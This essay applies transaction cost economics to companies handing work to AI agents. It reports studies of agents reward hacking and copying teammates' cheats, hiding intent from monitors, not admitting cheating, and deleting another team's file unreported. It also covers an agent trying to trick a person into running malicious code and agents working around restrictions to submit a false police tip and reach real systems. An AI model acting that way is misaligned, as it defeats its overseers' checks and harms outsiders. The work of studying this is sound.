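Suppose a company accepts the bookkeeping agent's work when a supplier's statement matches the company's records. If the two differ by $412, the agent can find and record the missing invoice or enter a $412 "adjustment", and the totals will match either way. AI researchers call the second option reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It resembles the usual form of opportunism in business, in which a partner follows the letter of a contract but defeats its purpose.

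The security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of this behavior in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

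| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

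(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.) The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between them and the worst. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data. It says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates depend on the scenarios it chose, so a deployer cannot assume that its own agents will cheat equally often.

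Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat. It counted any action that was outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions but may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

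### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents in all. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

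When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of their teammates' code from the previous round. A program marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the file was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were given an empty file but not the sentence.

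Once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single example was enough to change most models' behavior:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

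Many agents still cheated after seeing that earlier cheats had been rejected. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 also cheated.

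The habit also carried over to new work within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and no work was labeled as accepted. One agent in each network was designed to cheat in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating where honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% where they stayed silent. But a warning was much less effective once a cheat had been labeled as accepted. After the same warning,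 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat and 20% copied an unlabeled one.

GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about 80% of the agents, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary work, or whether it would spread among agents that do bookkeeping. But they are strong evidence that acceptance matters, because several experiments changed only the label on the same code.

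### Opportunism or error

This arguably counts as opportunism, because some models apparently know they are breaking a rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in AISI's tests and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. In *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions in other AISI tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. That attempt also suggests opportunism, because an accidental error would not normally involve deceiving anyone.

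Much like a contractor who keeps finding gaps in the contract, an agent can also look for another way to cheat when a rule blocks the first. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test.

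One argument for calling it error is that the agent gains no money and owns nothing. Williamson defines opportunism as self-interest seeking with guile, and it is unclear what interest an agent has in passing a test. Its training may have given it a strong tendency to produce whatever passes. If so, the agent is not protecting any interest of its own, and the fault lies in what its developers rewarded.

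Some of Vaid's results suggest confusion or imitation rather than calculation. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, so many of these agents may have assumed that the test was right. The note had less effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, where copying fell only from 95% to 81%. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An agent that aimed only to pass should have been less affected by who wrote the cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

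*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier sorted them into overlapping categories, labeling 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports. The true share of reward hacking may be higher, because users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a well-hidden cheat.

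On balance, some agents behave as if they were opportunistic, although they may lack the interests that make people so. This difference matters little when deciding whether to delegate a task, because the theory requires only that an agent might not follow instructions when the stakes are high and nobody can easily check. It matters more when choosing safeguards, because many commercial safeguards work by giving the other party something to lose. These do not work on an agent, which has no future orders to protect.

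If agents make honest errors, the deployer should explain what the check is for, remove bad examples from shared files and give agents an acceptable way to stop. Random checks will then give a fair estimate of how often they go wrong. If agents exploit checks, the deployer should keep some tests hidden, deny agents write access to them and have someone else approve the work. It should also distrust results from periods when agents could tell someone was watching. In the bookkeeping example, the deployer would prohibit unexplained adjustments to address the error and run a separate search for such entries to address the exploit.

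Both sets of precautions are usually practical, and Vaid's results support using them together. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before it does so. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them from spreading, but it would take little effort.

Penalties can have the effect that Ghoshal and Moran feared, although for a different reason. Vaid cites 2025 research in which developers trained a model using a monitor's judgment of the model's written reasoning. When the training pressure was strong, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention. An employee may learn to hide things out of resentment at being watched, whereas the model did so because its training rewarded concealment.

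An employer can seldom tell in advance which people are opportunistic, but a deployer can run a model through hundreds of trials before giving it real work, and each copy starts with the same tendencies. Choosing GPT-6.2 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash reduces the cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios from 62.8% to 0.8%, a larger change than any instruction achieved in Kouremetis's study. The trials help only as long as the supplier keeps providing the model that the deployer tested.

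### How a deployer becomes dependent on its supplier

Dependence on the supplier usually builds gradually. Employees adjust a prompt until the agent handles a difficult case correctly, and the wording may suit only that model. The agent stores a memory of past work on the supplier's computers, perhaps in a form that other models cannot use. Programmers connect the agent to the accounts through the supplier's tools. The staff also learn which of its answers to check, and some of that knowledge is useless with another model.

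Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for an agent, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost $80,000:

| What has to change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting and retesting prompts | $25,000 |
| Moving and correcting stored memory | $10,000 |
| Rebuilding connections to other software | $30,000 |
| Retraining staff | $15,000 |

These figures are illustrative. If the company plans to use the agent for two more years, the supplier can raise the price by almost $40,000 a year before switching would save the company money. The supplier can try to capture the $80,000 through hold-up, much as the carmaker could exploit the workshop's investment in its tool.

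A supplier can raise what a customer pays without announcing a higher price, by charging the same rate for a model that uses more computation per task or by moving a necessary feature into a more expensive plan. It can also restrict access, for example by imposing usage limits and then selling exemptions.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf bought some capacity for the same models elsewhere and promoted a Google model to its customers. As in a hold-up, Windsurf had to replace an essential input quickly, but this was not hold-up in the strict sense because Anthropic was not demanding better terms.

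A supplier can also hurt deployers without trying to exploit them, for example by retiring an old model to free up computers. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. A deployer that loses a model also loses the record of past work that justified light checking, and has to build up a new record with the replacement.

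When a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the new model may be safer or more dangerous. On Gray Swan's scenarios, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A customer would probably benefit from that switch, but would have to run its own tests to find out.

### Klotz on building software with rented AI

A company can reduce some of this dependence by using the agent to build something it then owns. David Klotz's *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* examines companies that use AI to write business software they would once have bought. In early 2026, fear that many companies would do this helped push an index of American software shares down about 25% in one quarter.

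Klotz classifies building software with an AI model as a hybrid of making and buying, no longer pure hierarchy, because the company owns the code and decides what it should do but pays an outside supplier for each use of the model that writes it. The supplier may also see the company's business rules and source code. Klotz's other reasons are that the same request can produce different code each time and that the models' abilities change within months.

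He considers this dependence milder than dependence on a traditional software vendor. A vendor often controls the format of a customer's data and the workflows the customer's staff have learned, whereas a company can take its own code to another AI supplier. He recommends building simple internal tools and software that sets a company apart from competitors. He recommends buying software for regulated functions and essential systems such as core banking, because established vendors already have the necessary certifications. A company that builds its own software also bears the consequences when that software fails, since suppliers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code.

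Calling the arrangement a hybrid may stretch Williamson's term, since a hybrid usually involves a long-term contract with safeguards for both sides. A factory that buys electricity by the kilowatt-hour is still a hierarchy. Klotz replies in effect that electricity does not learn the factory's business rules or produce different results from the same instructions. He also expects that people may eventually regard rented AI as a normal part of in-house development, as happened with cloud computing. His framework is conceptual, and he says it still needs testing on companies' actual decisions.

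The argument about portable code applies best to finished software. A payroll program still runs if the supplier withdraws the model that wrote it, but if an agent does the payroll itself every month, the work stops until the deployer finds a replacement. A deployer can therefore reduce its dependence on the supplier by having the agent write an ordinary program for any task that is stable enough.

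### Competition and the evidence on switching

Prices have fallen fast enough to make crude hold-up difficult. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But a supplier can exploit a dependent customer even while cutting its own price. If the rival in the example halves its price to $50,000 a year, two years with the rival would cost $180,000, including the cost of switching. The current supplier can therefore charge almost $90,000 a year and keep the customer. The customer's bill falls by about 10%, so its managers may not notice that they are paying almost $40,000 a year more than the rival charges new customers.

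Open-weight models provide stronger protection against withdrawal, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it unchanged. They also limit what suppliers of closed models can charge. However, Klotz notes that open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones, and Gray Swan's results suggest that they need more supervision. The four that Gray Swan tested for cheating did so in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Open-weight models are also more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In tests with 15 attacks, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had a 64.7% chance of being hijacked, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). A company that threatens to switch to an open-weight model has to count the cost of the extra checking as part of the price.

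In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 66% of customers had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year, 23% had made no change and 11% had switched suppliers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the market has changed considerably since the survey. Customers may stay because leaving is expensive, or because their supplier matches every improvement its rivals make. It would be a clearer sign of dependence if customers stayed after a rival had offered a better model at a lower price for some time.

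A deployer can make its threat to leave more credible by keeping its prompts and memory in plain text on its own computers and regularly running its tests on a second supplier's model. Suppose this costs the company in the example $20,000 a year and cuts its switching cost from $80,000 to $20,000. Its supplier could then overcharge it by at most $10,000 a year, down from $40,000. As protection against price increases alone, the precaution is worth its cost only if it prevents at least $20,000 a year in overcharging. It is easier to justify for work that cannot stop, because the company also needs a replacement if the supplier withdraws the model or cuts off access.

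## Losses to outsiders and responsibility that cannot be handed over

Transaction cost economics compares arrangements by their costs to the contracting parties. It leaves out losses to people outside the contract unless something makes the parties pay for them, so the cheapest arrangement for a firm can be dangerous for others. Those people often can't bargain, switch suppliers or sue, as an overcharged customer can.

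### A cheap check with expensive errors

Suppose a company reports customers with overdue bills to a credit agency. An employee spends $15 worth of time on each case and reports someone by mistake in 0.5% of them. An AI agent costs $1 per case. A quick check of its work costs $2 and leaves an error in 2% of cases, while a thorough check costs $8 and leaves an error in 0.4%. Each wrong report costs the company $50 for handling the complaint. It costs the customer $2,000, because her bank charges her more for a loan. With these illustrative figures, the average costs per case are:

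| Arrangement | Cost to the company | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with quick check | $4.00 | $40.00 | $44.00 |
| Employee | $15.25 | $10.00 | $25.25 |
| Agent with thorough check | $9.20 | $8.00 | $17.20 |

The company prefers the agent with the quick check, which saves it $11.25 per case compared with the employee. Once we count the customers' losses, this arrangement costs $18.75 more than the employee. The agent with the thorough check has the lowest total cost, so harm to others is sometimes a reason to check an agent more carefully instead of giving the work back to a person.

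The inequality for comparing an agent with a person can include these losses. Let X be the loss to outsiders from an undetected error, and let f be the share of that loss that the deployer expects to pay. The deployer then prefers the agent if:

a + k + q[d·r + (1 − d)(L + fX)] < h + u(L + fX)

As before, the agent costs a, the check costs k and the person costs h. The agent's error rate is q and the person's is u. The check finds a share d of the agent's errors. A detected error costs the deployer r, and an undetected one costs L. If f is 0, the deployer ignores harm to outsiders. If f is 1, its own costs include all of that harm, so its cheapest arrangement is also the cheapest overall.

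### How liability changes the choice

Liability raises f, the share of customers' losses that the company bears. If customers who are wrongly reported recover 10% of their losses on average, the agent costs the company $8 per case with the quick check and $10 with the thorough one, so the company still chooses the quick check. Above about 16%, the thorough check costs the company less. If no thorough check existed, the company would give the task back to the employee only if the share exceeded 37.5%.

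The share may well be low. A customer has to discover the report, connect it to the terms of her loan, prove the mistake and decide that $2,000 is worth a lawsuit. If one in ten does all this and recovers her full loss, the company pays 10% of the harm. A court could make up the difference by awarding ten times the loss, but this does not work against a company that cannot pay.

These figures are based on strict liability, under which the company pays for every proven error. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts accept the thorough check as sufficient care, a company that uses it owes nothing for the remaining errors, and the thorough check becomes the cheaper choice once the share exceeds 13%. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know how good each check is, and courts have little experience with new agents.

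Coase argued in 1960 that liability would make no difference to efficiency if bargaining cost nothing. The parties would then reach an efficient result whoever held the legal rights at the start, as Tadelis and Williamson summarize it. In the example, the thorough check saves customers $32 per case and costs the company $5.20, so the customers could pay for it and still gain. In practice, transaction costs prevent that deal, because nobody knows in advance whom the agent will report by mistake, and thousands of customers cannot negotiate with a company over its checking procedure.

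### Loyalty that a contract cannot buy

Damages cannot repair every loss. In a 1999 article on public and private bureaucracies, Williamson asked why a government employs its own diplomats when it could hire a firm. He added a hazard called probity to his theory. It concerns the loyalty and integrity with which people do their work. A president has to trust an ambassador to report a conversation accurately, including the parts the president would rather not hear. If the ambassador distorts it, the country may lose an ally, and refunding the ambassador's salary would not make up for that.

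On this view, some features of public agencies that usually look like faults are useful. Diplomats have little financial incentive to save money at the expense of their mission. Secure jobs make it easier for them to give unwelcome advice, and long careers build attachment to the service. A private firm could copy some of these features, but its owners would still have a claim on its profits. Williamson applied the argument to a few functions of the state and did not mean it as a general defense of public provision.

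He argued from the features of institutions, without data on how loyal public and private employees are. Job security can also protect an official who does poor work. The argument is therefore more useful for identifying work where disloyalty would be disastrous than for proving that a public agency prevents it.

Like a career diplomat, an AI agent doesn't profit from cutting corners. But a foreign ministry observes a diplomat for years before giving him an embassy, and the state can prosecute him if he betrays it. Neither safeguard works the same way on an agent. A government that rents an agent also has to trust the supplier, which can retrain the model. An agent might still draft a briefing for a diplomat to check, but to justify letting it negotiate alone, the government would need evidence of the agent's loyalty in situations that no test has covered.

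### When cutting costs damages quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why some work should stay under public control even if it requires no special loyalty. Their main case is prisons. A government can write a contract for the basic service, but it cannot foresee every way of running a prison more cheaply. A contractor may hire fewer or less qualified guards without breaking the contract, and prisoners may then suffer more violence.

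In the model, a manager can work on reducing costs or on improving quality. Effort e on costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on quality adds β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the prison, C, are:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

The government and the manager can see these effects but cannot prove them to a court, so no contract can reward or forbid them. The prison's owner decides on changes the contract does not cover. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, but to be paid for better quality he has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so he takes the damage from cost-cutting into account. But he gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can replace him and keep using his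 ideas. λ is the share of the gains that depends on his staying.

Each manager continues until another unit of effort, which costs 1, brings him a return of 1:

| | Effort on costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ[c′(e) − b′(e)]/2 = 1 | λβ′(i)/2 = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much, while the public manager cuts them too little. The private owner ignores b′(e), the damage to quality, when he decides how much effort to put into cutting costs. Both do too little to improve quality, and the public manager usually does less.

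For example, suppose each unit of cost-cutting saves 10, each unit of quality improvement adds 6, and carrying out x units of either takes effort worth x²/2. If λ is 0.8, the public manager receives 40% of the net gains. The total gain to society then depends on how much quality each unit of cost-cutting destroys:

| Quality lost per unit of cost-cutting | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
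| 2 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| 8 | −16.5 | 12.8 |

The private owner carries out 10 units of cost-cutting in both cases. When each unit destroys 8 in quality, the 10 units save 100 but destroy 80 in quality and take effort worth 50. The public manager carries out only 0.8 units. Public ownership is better once each unit of cost-cutting destroys more than about 4 in quality.

Private ownership can be better even when cost-cutting seriously damages quality. If a unit of quality improvement were worth 30 instead of 6, private ownership would be better even in the second case, by 307.5 to 289.3, because the private owner works harder on improvements. Hart and colleagues therefore add a condition to the case for public ownership, that quality improvements are unimportant or that public employees have nearly as much reason as a contractor to make them. Private ownership is clearly better when cost-cutting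 does little damage. It is also better when there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weak incentives.

Private provision always costs less in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower, so a government can't tell from a contractor's savings whether quality has suffered. Competition helps if users can judge quality and go elsewhere, because the contractor then loses money when quality falls. But prisoners can't change prisons, and the customers in the credit example can't choose who reports them.

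Hart and colleagues offer the model to organize the debate over private prisons, without claiming to settle it. They consider the case for public provision very strong for foreign policy, the police and the armed forces, and reasonably strong for prisons. They think contracting out suits garbage collection. These judgments assume that officials act in the public interest. If politicians take bribes, they may privatize too much, because a contractor can pay more for a secure position. If they use public jobs to reward supporters, they may privatize too little.

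A supplier that rents an AI agent to a government is in a position similar to the contractor's. If the contract specifies only response times, the supplier may be able to switch to a smaller, cheaper model without breaching it.

A private deployer that builds its own agent avoids this problem but can still harm outsiders, because bringing work in-house protects them only if the owner has a reason to count their losses. In the model, public ownership helps because the government cares about the damage and has the authority to refuse a change. A company that runs its credit reporting entirely in-house still saves $5.20 per case by using the quick check instead of the thorough one.

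### Which services American cities contract out

Levin and Tadelis (2010), in *Contracting for Government Services*, tested a related prediction on services in US cities. Their model compares a contractor's greater productive efficiency with the cost of administering the contract. It predicts that a city is more likely to use its own employees when good performance is hard to specify and enforce.

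They combined data on how cities provided their services with a survey of 23 city managers. The managers rated 30 common services, assuming that the city contracted them out to private firms, on how easy it would be to measure and monitor performance, whether the work was routine and predictable, and whether the city could easily replace the contractor if problems developed. These ratings correspond closely to measurement difficulty, uncertainty and the dependence that asset specificity creates.

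Cities were less likely to contract out services that were harder to contract for, as the model predicts. Characteristics of the cities also mattered, and Levin and Tadelis conclude that efficiency and politics both play an important part. The managers who rated the services did not make decisions for most of the cities in the data, which reduces the risk that they rated a service as difficult because their own city already provided it. However, there were only 23 managers, and they may have shared the same habits of thought.

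The study supports the idea that the predictors apply to public services, but it cannot show whether the risk of severe harm has a separate effect. The managers rated how hard each service would be to contract for, not how much harm a failure would do. Police work, for example, may stay public because a contract for it is hard to write, because mistakes can kill people, or because voters object to private police.

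City governments answer to voters, including many of the people a bad service would hurt, so they have some reason to count losses that a private company would ignore. A company may therefore hand AI agents work that a city in the same position would keep.

### Work that moves and responsibility that stays

When outsiders rely on a piece of work, the law often holds a particular person or firm responsible for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* argues that AI agents make it easier to have another organization carry out a task, but that responsibility for the result may stay with the original organization. For example, a company that has an outside agent rank its suppliers may still have to defend its choice to a regulator.

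The theory has two dimensions. Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether a result is correct, complete and defensible. Responsibility transferability is how far a contract, a professional rule or ordinary practice allows someone else to take over responsibility for the result. Together they predict one of three strategies:

| Strategy | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component: an outside agent or tool does the task | The result is cheap to check and responsibility can move | Extracting data from standard documents |
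| Integrated: the responsible organization keeps control of evidence, review and approval | The result is expensive to check, or responsibility cannot move | Reaching the conclusion of an audit |
| Dual-track: some parts move and the core stays | The work contains tasks of both kinds | Drafting a legal argument, then filing it in court |

Either obstacle is enough reason for the responsible organization to keep control. A certificate, a warranty or insurance can reduce both, so a task that is hard to check may still go to an outside provider if someone reliable guarantees it. The organization can also keep control while using outside computing, as long as it retains the evidence and the final decision.

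In an audit, an agent can retrieve invoices, compare them with contracts and flag anomalies. The auditor must then decide whether the evidence is sufficient and which errors are large enough to matter. *Redrawing the AI Map* cites American audit standards, which require documentation that supports the conclusions. The accounting firm signs a public company's audit report in its own name and must tell the regulator which partner led the audit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the company's chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify its financial reports. Investors rely on these reports but are not party to the company's contract with its auditor.

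The audit fits the theory, but it can't show which dimension matters, because its conclusion is hard to verify and responsibility for that conclusion is hard to hand over. Legal filings are a better test, because a lawyer can look up a cited decision in minutes to verify it but remains responsible for it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion in her own name, or the party to sign if it has no lawyer. Whoever presents the motion certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has a basis in law and fact. In its 2024 guidance, the American Bar Association likewise expects lawyers to verify AI output appropriately.

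Courts have enforced this duty. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other had signed the papers without checking the cases. As the theory predicts, the lawyers remained responsible for work they had handed to a machine.

The same case shows that a signature identifies whom the court can punish but prevents an error only if the signer reads the work. Developers who approve an agent's actions without checking them closely may be formally responsible in the same way. Requiring a signature therefore protects outsiders better when the signer has enough time and knowledge to refuse, and stands to lose something by approving bad work.

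Other rules give people a right to a human decision without naming who must make it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene. A company that used an AI agent to make credit decisions in Europe would have to consider this rule even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the company's employees.

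Responsibility can also become easier to transfer. *Redrawing the AI Map* gives the example of automated investment advice, which American firms offer as registered advisers, with Securities and Exchange Commission guidance on disclosure and oversight of the algorithms. The firm remains accountable for the advice its software produces. Utah's prescribing pilot goes further by letting a system issue some prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. What can be handed over therefore depends partly on current law, which legislators can change.

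The paper acknowledges that the theory's six illustrations, which also include supplier approval and clinical decisions, are not empirical tests. It would be more convincing to classify many tasks on both dimensions before finding out how organizations had divided them up.

A company can also lose the means to meet a responsibility it still holds. *Redrawing the AI Map* uses the term rule debt for the work that builds up when an organization's rules move from its official systems into informal instructions for agents. In the credit example, an employee might tell the agent not to report customers who have disputed a bill, and another might later delete that instruction to shorten the prompt. If a wrongly reported customer sues, the company may be unable to show which rule applied at the time or who changed it. Keeping dated versions of the instructions, with a named owner, would avoid this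 at little expense.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Knowing who is responsible doesn't help much if the harm is permanent. Tomašev and colleagues define reversibility as the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. They count drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible tasks, and sending an email, making a financial trade and deleting a database as irreversible ones.

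Reversibility changes the size of the loss in the cost comparison, but there are also two reasons to treat it as a separate condition. First, the comparison depends on an error rate that the deployer may have badly underestimated. If the agent's actions are reversible, the deployer can discover the underestimate and repair most of the damage. If they are not, it learns the true rate from losses it cannot undo. Second, the deployer may be able to reverse its own part of an action without reversing the effect on someone else. For example, a company can withdraw a wrong credit report, but by then the customer may have signed an expensive loan.

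Delaying an action can keep it reversible for longer. Suppose the company keeps the quick check but notifies each customer ten days before it sends a report. The notice costs $1, and three-quarters of the people whom the agent has listed by mistake object in time. The company's cost rises from $4 to $5 per case, while customers' losses fall from $40 to $10, not counting the time they spend objecting. The total of $15 is lower than the $17.20 for the thorough check. The company would also need less incentive to send the notice than to do the thorough check, since the notice saves it money if it pays more than about 3% of customers' losses.

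Tomašev and colleagues recommend "stricter liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, meaning points in a chain of delegation where someone must accept liability before the work continues. They also recommend a steeper authority gradient, meaning a larger gap in authority between whoever gives an instruction and whoever carries it out. This fits poorly with the research they cite from aviation and medicine, where a large gap discourages junior staff from pointing out mistakes. An agent already reluctant to question an order may become more reluctant just before an irreversible step. Requiring a second person's approval gives the deployer more control without relying on the agent to object.

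Many tasks are reversible until their last step. For example, an agent can fill in a form, and a person can read it before it goes out. This takes the person less time than doing the whole task, but it fails if the agent can submit the form by itself.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes agents that took such steps. The company grouped the behavior of its Claude models into four categories. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies.

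On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying that it might have information about one of the cases. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

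A test like this costs the company very little, and a false tip does not add to that cost. Had the tip reached a detective, the police would have borne the cost of investigating it, and a victim's family might have been given false hope. Anthropic states that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, this was partly due to the police's own precautions, since their site had already marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, for security reasons and at their request, so others cannot easily check its assessment.

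The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, almost twelve weeks after the event. People who don't know that an agent has harmed them cannot complain or sue, so a deployer may expect to pay almost none of the loss from such harm unless it has to report incidents. In this case, Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and published an account.

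Anthropic was both the supplier and the deployer in these cases. It built the model, chose the task and could stop the work at any time, so it had more control than almost any customer would. This is further evidence that ownership alone does not protect outsiders. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. An instruction to stop before submitting a form is such a restriction, so a deployer with no other safeguard depends on the agent to obey it.

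Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July, in which some of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

After the October cases, Anthropic began changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Cutting off access protects outsiders even if the new training fails, but a deployer whose agent needs the web for its ordinary work can't do this. Such a deployer can instead let the agent read pages and fill in forms, and have separate software hold every submission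 until a person releases it.

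## What organizations have handed to AI agents so far

An organization may keep a task away from AI agents because of transaction costs, because it thinks agents do the task badly or cost too much, or because a law forbids their use. Data on delegation support transaction cost economics only where its predictions differ from those of the simpler explanations.

### Predictions that data could contradict

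The two mappings make the following predictions about tasks that agents do equally well and at the same price:

| Predictor | If an agent is like a contractor | If an agent is like a subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Asset specificity | Organizations delegate less of the work that depends on knowing the organization, and more of it as they write that knowledge down | Organizations delegate this work as often as general work, but people who know the organization direct the agent more closely |
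| Uncertainty | People keep work whose requirements are likely to change, especially if it also depends on knowing the organization | Agents do this work, and people step in more often |
| Measurement difficulty | People keep work whose results are hard to check | Agents do this work if someone can follow their steps |
| Frequency | Organizations delegate frequent tasks more often than rare ones | The same |

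If capability alone mattered, agents' success rates would predict delegation, and the four predictors would not improve the prediction. If price mattered most, organizations would delegate wherever an agent costs much less than a person's time. If the law were the barrier, delegation would change suddenly when the law changed. If habit were the explanation, two teams with the same task would treat it differently because they use different tools.

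Most of the available data come from companies that sell agents. These companies can see the tasks their customers delegate but not the ones their customers keep, which makes the prediction about frequency especially hard to test.

### Frequent tasks

People use AI heavily for a small number of tasks. In November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use in the Claude chat app, according to Anthropic's January 2026 usage report. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its API, use also became more concentrated in the most common tasks.

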